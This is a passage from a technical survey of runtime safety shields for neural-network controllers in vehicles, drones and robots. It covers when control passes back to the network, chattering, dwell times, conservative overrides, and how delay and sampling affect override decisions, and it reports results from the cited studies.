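While the program is in control, the network trains in the background. At every step, the shield computes the network's proposed action, adds random noise to it and simulates the result for one step. An action that would have triggered an override gets a reward of −20,000, one that would have reached the target gets 10,000, and any other gets a small penalty that grows with the distance to the target. The network never learns from the program's actions, because it might start to imitate a controller that performs worse. Retraining stops when control returns to the network, so the network that acts is the same one that passed the simulated return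 test.

In 10,000 runs from random starting points, 456 included an override. The program was in control for 70,974 steps in total, an average of about 156 steps in each of those runs. That is long compared with the network's own test runs, which averaged about 139 steps. The network was also retrained about 71,000 times as a result. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the program from 1,000 starting points. Each run ended at the target, at the first action that would have triggered an override, or after 500 steps.

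| Network | Would have triggered an override | Reached the target | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After 20,000 retraining rounds | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| After 50,000 retraining rounds | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| After 71,000 retraining rounds | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| After 3 million more rounds of initial training | 78 | 879 | 43 |

The last row supports retraining during overrides. Ordinary training starts each run at a random place and spends most of its time where the network already does well, whereas retraining collects many of its examples near the switching boundary, where the network had just made a mistake. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the table gives little evidence of how well the improvement would carry over to a new course.

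The artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, shows why the program sometimes cannot keep control permanently. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the controller cannot remove insulin, so the program switches the pump off. If the pump stayed off, the patient's blood sugar would become dangerously high. Control returns to the network when a simulation with T = 10 predicts no further override.

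Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the network's initial training early. The program overrode the network in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 test runs without the program, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, while the retrained network never did and earned 2.9 times the average reward. The original network had a lot of room to improve, since it failed every time. The paper reports only 61 retraining updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each had at least one step under the program.

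Neither experiment tests the return conditions on their own. Phan and colleagues write that the conditions prevent frequent switching and that the exact values of T and ε made little difference. But their tables show the benefit of retraining and don't compare these conditions with a rule that checks at every step whether to return control to the network.

### SOTER: returning inside a smaller set

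*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a robot programming framework whose safety argument covers the return of control. The engineer supplies a safe outer set of states, which the robot never leaves while the program is in control, and a smaller set inside it. The program takes control when some action could take the robot out of the outer set within two decision periods. The supervised controller regains control only once the robot is in the inner set.

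The test looks two periods ahead because the decision module runs only once per period. If the module does not intervene in the current period, the robot will be one period closer to the edge at the next decision, and the program may need up to another period to act.

The framework requires three things of the sets and the program:

- If the program is in control in the outer set, the robot stays in the outer set.
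- From any state in the outer set, the program eventually brings the robot into the inner set and keeps it there for at least one period.
- From any state in the inner set, no sequence of actions can take the robot out of the outer set within two periods.

The safety proof uses only the first and third requirements. The third also guarantees that control does not go straight back to the program, because the test for an override cannot succeed in the inner set. The second ensures that the supervised controller eventually gets control back, a property that the braking vehicle at the wall lacks.

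SOTER never has to simulate the supervised controller, because the third requirement covers every possible action. It therefore works for a network that has random outputs or changes during operation. Phan and colleagues object that SOTER's return condition is more conservative than theirs because it ignores what the network would do.

How well this rule prevents chattering depends on the inner set. The requirements guarantee the supervised controller only one period before the next override. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². With periods of 0.1 seconds, the program takes over above 19.6 m/s. The largest inner set that the third requirement permits contains every speed up to 19.6 m/s. With that set, the vehicle goes through the same cycle as under the one-step rule, only 0.2 m/s slower, with two separate overrides in every seven steps. An inner set that ends at 19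 m/s prevents this. Desai and colleagues mention the trade-off and leave the choice to the programmer. In their main drone experiment, they chose the largest permitted set, so there was no gap between the two tests.

The drone's battery module has a very wide gap between the charge levels at which the program takes control and returns it. The program lands the drone when the remaining charge might otherwise become too low for a landing, and it returns control to the network only when the battery is above 85%. With the smallest permitted gap, the drone could take off again after a few moments of charging and have to land almost immediately.

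In tests with standard autopilot software as the supervised controller, a drone flew between four points in 10 seconds using the autopilot alone, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the program alone and 14 with both. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 km, the program took over and averted a possible failure 109 times. The supervised controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

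There were also 34 crashes. In each, the decision module had switched to the program, but the computer had not run it in time. The proof assumes that the program runs at least once per period, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

### A gap between thresholds, or a minimum time

Mehmood and colleagues' distributed shield for groups of robots sets the gap between the override and return thresholds as a multiple of λ, the most that a robot's barrier value could fall in one step. The program takes over when the value drops below λ and returns control when it exceeds mλ, where m is greater than 1. Since each step lowers the value by at most λ, the network can act for at least m steps before the next override. However, λ depends on the state, so this minimum is guaranteed only if λ does not grow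 in the meantime, as it might for a robot that speeds up.

At the speed limit, λ is 0.2 m/s. With m = 4, control returns to the network when the speed drops below 19.2 m/s, and the braking vehicle's first speed below that is 19 m/s. The safety proof still holds because any value above mλ is also above λ. The verified program suits this rule because it always picks the action that raises the barrier values fastest, so it reaches the upper threshold quickly.

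A gap can be hard to define when no single number measures how safe a state is. Requiring the program to keep control for a minimum time, called a *dwell time*, is easier. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems, where alternating too quickly between two controllers can destabilize a machine even if either controller alone would keep it stable.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a dwell time for an earlier delivery robot with the same 1 m limit. They simulated the program from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each and recorded how long it took to settle on the path. They used the longest time from any state in the safe region, 12.45 seconds, as the dwell time for every override.

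Keeping the program in control for the worst-case time after every override slows the robot. At the program's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds. The test track had sharp corners joined by straights of 7.5 and 10 m, so one override at a corner kept the program in control for more than half of the next straight. The network alone averaged 0.73 m/s on this track but strayed up to 1.38 m from the path. With the shield, the robot stayed within 0.71 m of the path but averaged 0.492 m/s, barely faster than the 0.490 m/s of the program alone. On a gently curving track, where the shield apparently never had to act, the shielded robot was as fast as with the network alone.

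A timer also doesn't depend on what the machine is doing. If the vehicle at the speed limit had to brake for 12.45 seconds after each override, it would stop after four seconds and stand still for the rest. Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time as a looser alternative. It allows some quick switches as long as the average interval between switches is long enough, but the shield would have to monitor the return of control more closely.

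Requiring the program to keep control for a minimum time preserves the safety proof, since the program is safe for as long as it acts, but requiring this of the network does not. If the network regained control at 19.5 m/s and had to keep it for five steps, the vehicle would reach 20.5 m/s and the shield could not prevent it. A minimum time for the network needs a proof that no action can cause harm within that time. SOTER's third requirement provides this for two periods.

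In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues replaced the timer with a computed ellipse of states around perfect path-following, well inside the safe region. Control returns to the network as soon as the robot's state enters the ellipse. A factor α below 1 can shrink the ellipse to prevent chattering at its edge. In simulation, α values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no consistent difference, as expected given the wide gap the ellipse already leaves at α = 1. When the robot drove a real urban route under a network trained to copy a human driver, the program took control about once per run and never for longer than 1.05 seconds. The robot and its programs had changed since the earlier study, so the return condition does not account for all of the improvement on that study's 12.45 seconds.

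Their argument that dwell times are unnecessary inside the ellipse relies on an energy-like function that decreases under the program. Nobody has shown that it also decreases under the network, so the network might still leave the ellipse at once. Safety comes from the forward test, but as in the Neural Simplex Architecture, the step in the pseudocode that returns control sends the network's action untested. The proof must therefore also show that no network action can take the robot from the ellipse out of the safe region within one step of 0.05 seconds. This is probably true because the gap between the ellipse and the edge of the safe region is so wide, but testing that action too would remove the need to check.

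The same shield can also switch between programs during a recovery, which could itself cause chattering. Jäger and colleagues prevent this by allowing a switch only to a program with a shorter worst-case recovery time. Since there are finitely many programs, the switching has to stop.

### Blending the two actions

Instead of switching, a shield can mix the two actions and send

(1 − σ)·network(s) + σ·program(s),

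where the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches the safety boundary. Suppose σ rises evenly from 0 at 19 m/s to 1 at 20 m/s. The vehicle's acceleration is then 2 − 7σ, which is zero at σ = 2/7. The vehicle settles at about 19.3 m/s and stays there, with no switching at all. The program's weight of 2/7 equals its share of the steps in the chattering example, since it has to cancel the same amount of acceleration.

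The invariant's proof covers only the program, and the mixture is a new controller. Mixing two good actions can produce a bad one. If the network steers left around a post and the program steers right, the average steers straight into the post. Jäger and colleagues note more generally that the two actions can cancel out, and the machine can come to rest where neither controller would have left it. They add that a weighting function that is safe enough to prove correct may have to bring in the program earlier than necessary.

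The designer can keep the old proof by having the shield run the one-step test on the blended action and send the program's action if the test fails. Mixing then smooths control when the blended action passes, and safety does not depend on it. Without that test, the designer needs a new proof. It could resemble the one for the comparison rule, in which the program stays safe despite an error on its action, with the permitted error shrinking as σ grows.

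### Predicting future corrections

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues worked on the *model predictive safety filter*, a shield that can choose any action, not just the network's or the program's. At each step, an optimizer searches for a sequence of actions that respects all limits despite bounded model errors and ends in a small invariant. The standard filter picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the network's proposal and sends only that action.

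The standard filter chatters because it minimizes only the current correction. It lets the machine run towards the boundary at nearly full speed as long as a safe sequence remains, and then has to make a large correction. Once the machine has moved back, the filter passes the network's next proposal unchanged, and the machine heads for the boundary again.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the quantity that the optimizer minimizes to the sum of the next M corrections,

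Σ w(j)·‖network(sⱼ) − aⱼ‖², for j from 0 to M − 1,

where aⱼ is the planned action j steps ahead and w(j) is a weight, for which they used 0.85ʲ. A small correction now is worthwhile if it avoids a large one later. To estimate the future proposals, the filter simulates the network alone on the model. Close to a boundary, this simulation may run through states that the filter will never let the machine reach, so the estimates can be wrong. Wrong estimates make the ride less smooth, but they do not make it unsafe.

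The proof still holds because the limits on the sequence haven't changed. If a safe sequence exists now, the shield can drop its first action and append one action from the program that keeps the machine in the small invariant. This gives a safe sequence for the next step, whatever objective the optimizer minimizes. The new objective changes only which safe sequence the filter selects.

In a test of the filter on a small drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, a conventional controller directed the drone to fly 1.5 m to either side while the filter limited it to 0.75 m and 0.5 m/s. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each and includes an older remedy, which penalizes every change in the commands. The third column combines all changes between successive commands into one number.

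| Filter | Corrected steps | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (M = 1) | 76 | 30.3 | 0.46 |
| Standard, with penalty on changes | 299 | 15.9 | 0.44 |
| M = 2 | 81 | 23.2 | 0.45 |
| M = 5 | 175 | 13.7 | 0.42 |
| M = 10 | 194 | 6.2 | 0.30 |

With M = 10, the drone's back-and-forth movement near the boundary shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. But the filter corrected 39% of the steps, up from 15%, because it starts earlier and makes many small corrections instead of a few abrupt ones. The filter that shook the drone more would therefore look better if judged only by the number of interventions.

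The penalty on changes also reduced the shaking, but it applies everywhere, including far from any boundary. In a simulation where a cart followed a fast but safe zigzag, the filter with the penalty kept interfering, while the standard and multi-step filters did not interfere.

Simulated tests on a cart and pole, where two of the three supervised controllers were trained networks, gave similar results. The rate of change of the commands fell by up to 73%, and each optimization took about 7% longer with M = 2 and 60% longer with M = 10. However, the method needs a copy of the supervised controller that it can query about states the machine has not reached. This is possible with a network but not with a human pilot, for whom the filter would have to use an approximate model.

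## Overriding too often: where conservatism comes from

A shield that overrode the network on every step would be safe, because the verified program would always be in control. Bastani therefore gives a shield two goals, keeping the machine safe and using the network as often as possible, but requires a guarantee only for safety. A conservative rule does poorly on the second goal because it overrides harmless actions.

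### When an override is unnecessary

Shi and colleagues call an override necessary if it prevents a violation of the safety limits, and unnecessary if no violation would have followed had the network continued. Nobody can observe this directly, because the override changes what happens next. Finding out requires simulating the run without the override, and the answer depends on how long the simulation lasts and which controller acts in it.

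Suppose a vehicle is 20 m from a wall and a shield overrides a network that would hold its speed at 10 m/s. If the simulated network continues for one second, the vehicle is 10 m from the wall and the override looks unnecessary. If the simulation runs for three seconds and the network never brakes, the vehicle hits the wall after two, so the override looks necessary. But if the network acts for one step and a program that brakes at 5 m/s² then takes over, the vehicle stops 9 m short of the wall, so the override could have come later.

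Under this last test, the one-step rule makes no unnecessary overrides if its invariant is the whole recoverable set, because it then rejects only actions from which the program could not recover. If the network stays in control instead, some of the same overrides may be unnecessary, because the network might have braked harder than the program can.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran such simulations for robot arms whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They studied monitors that raise an alarm when a task seems to be failing, not verified shields, but the same question arises. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the network every 8 or 10 steps, then ran the simulation forward from each saved state at least four times with small random changes to the actions. Each run had only the time left in the original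 attempt.

One network failed in 66 of 481 runs. In 14 of those failures, the network had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it continued alone from at least one of the saved states. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes released the object, and pulled back. Whether the robot can recover from a state therefore depends on what it is allowed to do next.

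### Why override counts and failure counts differ

A shield may need many overrides to prevent one failed run, because each override lasts one step and the danger can last longer. Overrides that outnumber the runs that fail without a shield are therefore not necessarily unnecessary. In the platoon of eight cars, the shield made 27 overrides for every run that failed without it, yet Zhu and colleagues report that every state in which it intervened was unsafe.

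Shi and colleagues point out that an override can also create new dangers by putting the machine on a different path, where the network may propose unsafe actions that it would never have proposed on the original one. The shield must override those actions too, even though they have no counterpart in the run without a shield.

The number of overrides has a lower limit, however. Until the first override, a shielded run is identical to an unshielded run with the same starting state and disturbances, so every run that would fail without the shield must contain at least one override. The counts of Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this limit, sometimes narrowly, as with the quadcopter's 182 failures and 185 overrides. But for the longer pendulum of Shi and colleagues, the network alone failed in 166 runs and the Aegis shield made only 120 overrides, so those two counts cannot come from runs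 with the same starting states and disturbances.

Judging each override separately is more informative. Zhu and colleagues did this for the 18-variable oscillator and found that 74% of its 93,703 overrides prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the other roughly 24,000 to the way they build the program. Their search rewards a program for imitating the network but heavily penalizes unsafe states. When the network makes many unsafe decisions, the penalty dominates, and the resulting program is cautious and unlike the network. Its invariant then presumably leaves out states that the network can cross safely.

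### A program that needs too much room

Even a perfect override rule is conservative if the program is weak. From 10 m/s, a program that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, while one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. If the network holds its speed, the one-step rule first overrides it when the vehicle is less than 11 m from the wall with the stronger program, and less than 21 m with the weaker one. A network that would brake at 4 m/s² starting 15 m from the wall would stop in time, but the weaker program takes over about 6 m before that point.

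A better solver would not help, because the invariant already covers every state from which the weaker program can stop the vehicle. The designer has to improve the program or change when it takes over, as gatekeeper does by searching for a later takeover that would still be safe.

The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues built in 2025 shows how much the program matters. Its program steered towards a point always 1 m ahead and never drove faster than 0.5 m/s. In a simulation that started half a metre from the path, the robot weaved from side to side, and the weaving died down too slowly to meet the criterion for recovery. The safe region had to exclude this starting state, so it covered only states from which the robot would stay within 0.681 m of the path, although the safety limit was 1 m.

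On the track with sharp corners, that program averaged 0.490 m/s. A more flexible conventional controller, which slows down for bends and adjusts its lookahead distance, averaged 0.949 m/s on the same track and never strayed more than 0.734 m. It had no safety certificate at the time, but Jäger and colleagues based the programs in their 2026 shield on it.

### An invariant smaller than the recoverable set

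Even with a good program, the rule overrides unnecessarily if the invariant covers only part of the recoverable set. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect by varying the maximum degree of the barrier polynomial. A higher degree lets the invariant's boundary follow the recoverable set more closely. A dash means that the solver found no suitable invariant within two hours.

| System | Degree | Time to verify (s) | Overrides | Added running time |
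|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | – | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | – | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24.0 | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 2 | 172.9 | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 4 | 540.2 | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 8 | – | – | – |

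(This experiment used a different set-up from the paper's main one, so these counts are not comparable with the overrides reported elsewhere for the same systems.)

Raising the invariant's degree from 4 to 8 removed 24% of the pendulum's overrides but only 4% of the self-driving car's. Apparently, either the invariant's shape was not the main problem for the car, or degree 8 was still too low to fix it.

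How much computation a higher degree adds depends on the number of state variables. A polynomial in the pendulum's two variables has up to 15 terms at degree 4 and 45 at degree 8, so the extra work is hardly noticeable. With the car's four variables, the maximum rises from 70 to 495, and the shield has to evaluate the terms at every step. With the platoon's 16 variables, a polynomial of degree 8 can have more than 735,000 terms, which explains why the solver ran out of time.

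### Allowances for the worst case

A proof that covers disturbances must assume the worst one within the bounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes filters that use such bounds to compute the set of states from which a violation is still avoidable. The least restrictive of them intervene only at the boundary of that set. But even these filters are conservative if the disturbance bounds are too wide, because the computed set is then too small.

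Suppose the vehicle's program can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. A shield with a single invariant for both conditions must allow for wet-road braking, so it must keep 20 m free at 10 m/s even on a dry day.

The computation itself adds conservatism, because the boxes that verifiers draw around the possible states can grow even when the true set does not. Control engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the possible states form a square, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. An upright box around the rotated square is about 1.41 times as wide as the original. The verifier treats every state in that box as possible, so the next step rotates the whole box and requires a larger one around it. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. If such a box overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier has to leave the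 starting states out of the invariant.

Shapes with curved sides reduce this growth. In 2026, Jäger and colleagues used a tool that describes each set by a polynomial plus a small interval for the remaining error. Starting from smaller sets also helps, because there is less to enclose.

### Assembling the safe region at runtime

The 2026 shield of Jäger and colleagues addresses several of these causes. It uses more than one program, computes detailed regions in advance, and at runtime accounts only for the conditions the robot is about to meet. The robot's state is its sideways distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path, and the condition that varies is the path's curvature.

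Before the robot drives, Jäger and colleagues prepare each program as follows:

1. They find an ellipse of states around perfect path-following. Inside it, they prove that the program draws neighbouring trajectories together, whatever the curvature.
2. They divide the range of curvatures into narrow bands. Left-hand and right-hand bends of the same sharpness belong to separate bands.
3. For each band, they start with all states as a single cell and compute every state the robot could reach from that cell in 3.5 seconds.
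4. If the computed set stays within 1 m of the path and at some moment lies entirely inside the ellipse, they certify the cell. Otherwise, they split the cell and try again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. They record the longest time that any certified cell needed to reach the ellipse, which is the program's worst-case recovery time.

The certified cells for a band form the program's safe region in that band. Because the cells are small, the region can have an irregular shape that no single ellipse could match.

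While the robot drives, the shield estimates the range of curvatures the robot might meet during a recovery and intersects only the regions for the bands in that range. Leaving a band out can only enlarge the intersection, so the network gets more freedom on a stretch without sharp bends. In the same way, if the road ahead were known to be dry, a shield could use the vehicle's 10 m stopping distance.

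The shield's safety therefore depends partly on its estimate of the path's curvature, which it gets by fitting a circle to nearby points. If it uses many points, it may smooth out a sharp bend and accept an action from which the program could not recover. If it uses few, noise can look like a bend and trigger unnecessary overrides. Jäger and colleagues used a window of five points on either side in idealized simulations and 30 in more realistic tests. Even so, the estimated curvature jumped after the robot replanned its path, causing one brief false alarm.

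The shield uses two programs chosen from 24 versions of the path follower. One drives at up to 1 m/s and has the larger certified region, and the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s. During a recovery, the slower program can start from a state that only it can handle and later pass control to the faster one. The shield allows this switch only when the robot is already heading back towards the path.

### Simulation and robot results

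In the first simulations, the robot followed exactly the equations used in the proofs. The supervised controller was one of the path followers, and a deliberate fault reversed its steering for three seconds. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

| Programs | Mean distance from path at takeover (m) | Greatest distance at takeover (m) | Mean recovery time (s) | Greatest distance in any run (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
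| Slower only | 0.406 | 0.601 | 2.82 | 0.982 |
| Faster only | 0.392 | 0.656 | 2.34 | 0.964 |
| Both | 0.439 | 0.706 | 2.46 | 0.967 |
| Both, without the heading condition | 0.438 | 0.678 | 2.41 | 0.977 |

No run broke the 1 m limit. A greater distance at takeover means the shield waited longer before intervening. Compared with the faster program alone, using both programs let the robot stray about 5 cm further on average before takeover, a 12% improvement. The row for the slower program alone is not a fair comparison, because the supervised controller was also slower in those runs. All the shields assembled their regions at runtime, so the table does not show how much runtime assembly contributes.

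On the real robot, a prediction of one 0.05-second step was not enough. Jäger and colleagues therefore had the shield predict where the network's action would lead if the robot kept it up for longer. They repeated the fault tests on circular tracks with three curvatures, using each program alone and both together. Adding up their results gives these totals, in which a takeover is one continuous period under a program:

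| Prediction (s) | Takeovers | Violations | Greatest distance from path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

All three violations with the half-second prediction occurred when both programs were in use and control went straight to the faster one. Only the longest prediction kept the robot within 1 m in every test, and the robot then never used the outer third of its allowed space. A longer prediction makes the rule more conservative because it holds the network's current action fixed for longer, even though the network may be about to change it. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, testing half a second of steady driving instead of a tenth would move the first override from 11 to 15 m from the wall.

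The final test was the urban drive with the network trained to copy a human driver, and the shield predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. The shield took over briefly once per run, mostly at a sharp bend near the end. Jäger and colleagues attribute the small number of takeovers to the larger safe region, but the network may simply have driven well. They report no runs with the network alone or with a more conservative shield, either of which would help show which explanation is right.

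### What conservatism costs

Overriding too often usually delays the task. A vehicle that starts braking 20 m from every obstacle arrives later than one that starts at 10 m. In the worst case, the machine stays safe but never finishes, like the robot that kept retreating to the pocket in the hallway.

A rule that checks only for collisions could allow a series of detours that leaves a drone without enough battery to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier runtime filters mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and feasible manoeuvres. Its framework also checks whether, after a command, the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

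If the network is still learning, conservative overrides can affect what it learns. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with planned recoveries earned 29% more reward than those trained with a program that used no information about the task.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many unnecessary interventions a system can make before it loses more time than it saves, when each intervention stops the robot arm and restarts the task. Catching a failure early saves at most the rest of that attempt, while a false alarm adds a reset and a whole new attempt. Successful runs are also far more common than failures, so there are more chances for a false alarm. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the resets took more time than they saved. For the network that failed in 66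 of 481 runs, that allows at most about 14 false alarms. One real monitor, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5%, made the robot slower than never intervening.

These limits do not carry over directly to a shield, because a failed attempt in those tests only wasted time, while a collision can do far more harm, and an override usually disturbs the task less than a full restart. But the same calculation applies, so an override rule for a network that rarely fails needs a very low rate of unnecessary overrides to avoid slowing it down.

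### A poor rule or a poor network

A high override count may mean that the rule is too strict or that the network often proposes unsafe actions. Keeping the rule fixed while changing the network can help distinguish these causes. Jäger and colleagues (2025) tested the same shield with a fully trained network and with one whose training they had deliberately cut short.

| Track | Training | Speed alone (m/s) | Speed with shield (m/s) | Greatest distance alone (m) | Greatest distance with shield (m) |
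|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle curves | full | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.227 | 0.192 |
| Gentle curves | cut short | 0.784 | 0.589 | 2.875 | 0.589 |
| Sharp corners | full | 0.730 | 0.492 | 1.375 | 0.708 |
| Sharp corners | cut short | 0.805 | 0.500 | 2.753 | 0.936 |

On the gentle curves, the shield hardly slowed the fully trained network but slowed the other by a quarter. The rule was the same for both, so the difference came from the networks. At the sharp corners, both shielded robots drove at about the program's speed. Even the fully trained network broke the 1 m limit there without the shield, so some overrides were necessary. But the fixed dwell time kept the program in control long after many dangers must have passed, and a better network would have avoided that slowdown only by never triggering an override.

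The reverse test keeps the network fixed and changes the rule. In the polynomial-degree experiment, the more permissive invariant eliminated nearly 10,000 of the pendulum's overrides, so the network did not cause those. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the overrides in their main experiment to the networks. The evidence from the platoon and the 74% figure for the oscillator support that explanation for those two systems.

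Retraining the network can hide a poor rule. Phan et al. and Banerjee et al. both penalize the network during training for each action that triggers an override. The network learns to avoid dangerous actions, but also safe ones that the rule forbids. If it were trained this way with the program that brakes at 2.5 m/s², it would learn to slow down 21 m from the wall. The override count could fall to zero while the vehicle remained as slow as before, so a designer also has to compare the time the task takes with the time it takes under a more permissive rule.

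## Decisions made too late: delay, sampling and model error

The proof of the one-step rule assumes that the machine responds to commands at once, the sensors report its true state, the model predicts the next state exactly, and the check finishes on time. If any of these assumptions fails, the shield can apply its rule correctly and still switch to the program too late to recover.

### Delay between a command and its effect

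Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall carries out each command 0.2 seconds after the shield sends it. As before, it starts 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with a margin of 1.5 m, and the network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². The one-step rule again accepts the first proposal, rejects the second and sends the command to brake. But two commands to accelerate are still on their way, so the vehicle speeds up for 0.3 seconds in all and loses

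1.4 × 0.3 × 10.3 = 4.326 m

of margin. When the brakes come on, the margin is −2.83 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 5.3 m/s.

The first decision therefore needed a margin of 4.326 m, three times the 1.414 m that the rule demanded. To repair the rule, the shield has to test the state in which the program's action could first take effect after the network's. It keeps a list of the commands that it has sent but the machine has not yet carried out, and proceeds as follows:

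1. Simulate the commands on the list. The result, ŝ, is the state in which a new command will take effect.
2. Simulate one step of the network's proposed action from ŝ.
3. If the resulting state lies in the invariant, send the network's action. Otherwise, send program(ŝ).

The induction then works as before, with ŝ in place of the current state. The distance a proposal needs depends heavily on the commands in the list. If both pending commands are full braking, they leave the margin unchanged and slow the vehicle to 9 m/s, so the same proposal needs only 1.274 m.

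The program has to run on ŝ because its action for the current state may be wrong by the time it takes effect. Suppose the pendulum leans 2 degrees to the left and swings to the right at 20 degrees per second. After 0.2 seconds at that speed, it leans 2 degrees to the right, and the program of Zhu and colleagues would push about one and a half times as hard as it would have at the start. Running a verified program on old states makes it a different controller, which the original verification does not cover.

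### Observations that arrive late

Late sensor readings cause the same problem. The shield can use the commands it has sent since the last reading to simulate its own vehicle forward to the present, but it has no such record for a pedestrian. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, build shields that account for everything another road user might have done since the last reading.

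The method divides positions and speeds into a finite grid and models driving as a game. At each step, an opponent chooses how the other road user moves, and the shielded car chooses an action. For every state, an algorithm finds all the actions after which the car can still avoid a collision forever, whatever the opponent does. The resulting table serves as both invariant and program. The states with at least one safe action form the invariant, and the shield replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action from the table.

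With a delay of δ steps, the shield has only the last observed state and the δ actions it has sent since, which together give a set of possible current states. An action must be safe in all of them and leave a safe choice at the next step, when the information will be just as old. In one model, a pedestrian can walk 1 m per half-second step, so after a delay of three steps the pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the last observed position.

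A table with an entry for every combination of state and pending actions would grow exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore solve the game without a delay first, then increase the delay one step at a time. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so they delete lost states before each increase. In the pedestrian example, the computation took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

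The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, after its standard driver was made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without signals. With no delay, the shielded car braked continuously until it was out of danger. With longer delays, it braked earlier and often in several bursts, because the shield intervened in case the other driver made the worst possible move, then returned control when that didn't happen. Allowing for delay can therefore bring back the switching that a return condition is meant to prevent. None of the tests ended in a collision.

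A simpler experiment measured the effect of the delay. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to keep the two from colliding. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

When several actions were safe, these shields picked the one that left the robot the most steps away from a collision, averaged over the states it might be in. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried picking the action that led to states able to tolerate the longest delay. The results were similar because both methods usually chose the same action.

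### What happens between two samples

At 10 m/s, the vehicle moves 1 m per step. With a thin obstacle across the road, the vehicle can be half a metre in front of it at the start of a step and half a metre behind it at the end. Both states are safe, so a rule that tests only those states accepts an action that drives the vehicle through the obstacle. The barrier function of Zhu and colleagues has the same problem, because its conditions compare only the states at the start and end of a step.

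The running example doesn't show this problem because everything behind the wall is unsafe and the vehicle never reverses, so the vehicle's position at the end of a step is always the most dangerous one.

One repair is to thicken the obstacle. If a vehicle travels at most 1 m between two samples, it is always within half a metre of one of the sampled positions, so half a metre of padding on each side of the barrier catches every crossing. But the same padding narrows a 2 m gap between two obstacles to 1 m, which may be too narrow for the vehicle. The alternative is to check the whole path. Musau and colleagues do this with reachable sets, which enclose the racing car's whole predicted path in a chain of boxes. This takes more computation, but narrow gaps stay open if the boxes are small enough.

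### A network that chooses its own control interval

More can happen during a longer step. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train networks to choose the step length. At each update, the network outputs an action and how long to hold it, up to eight times the shortest interval. Fewer updates save computation and communication.

The override rule has to take the chosen interval into account. If the vehicle at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, it uses up 5.82 m of margin instead of 1.41. Haroon and colleagues predict one critical quantity q, such as the pendulum's angle, at the end of the interval τ:

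q̂ = q + τ·q̇ + ½τ²·q̈

Here q̇ is the rate at which q changes, and q̈ is its acceleration according to a linear model. If q̂ is beyond a threshold on either side, a linear-quadratic regulator takes over for the shortest interval.

This rule checks only the end of the interval. Suppose the pendulum swings outwards at 40 degrees per second, and the network's push slows it by 200 degrees per second every second. The formula puts the pendulum back where it started after 0.4 seconds, but 4 degrees further out after 0.2 seconds. That could matter, because the threshold is only 1.9 degrees below the angle at which the regulator would need more torque than the motor has. Checking the whole interval would be easy here because the formula describes a parabola. If the peak falls within the interval, the shield only has to test the peak value, q − q̇²/(2q̈), as well as the value at the end.

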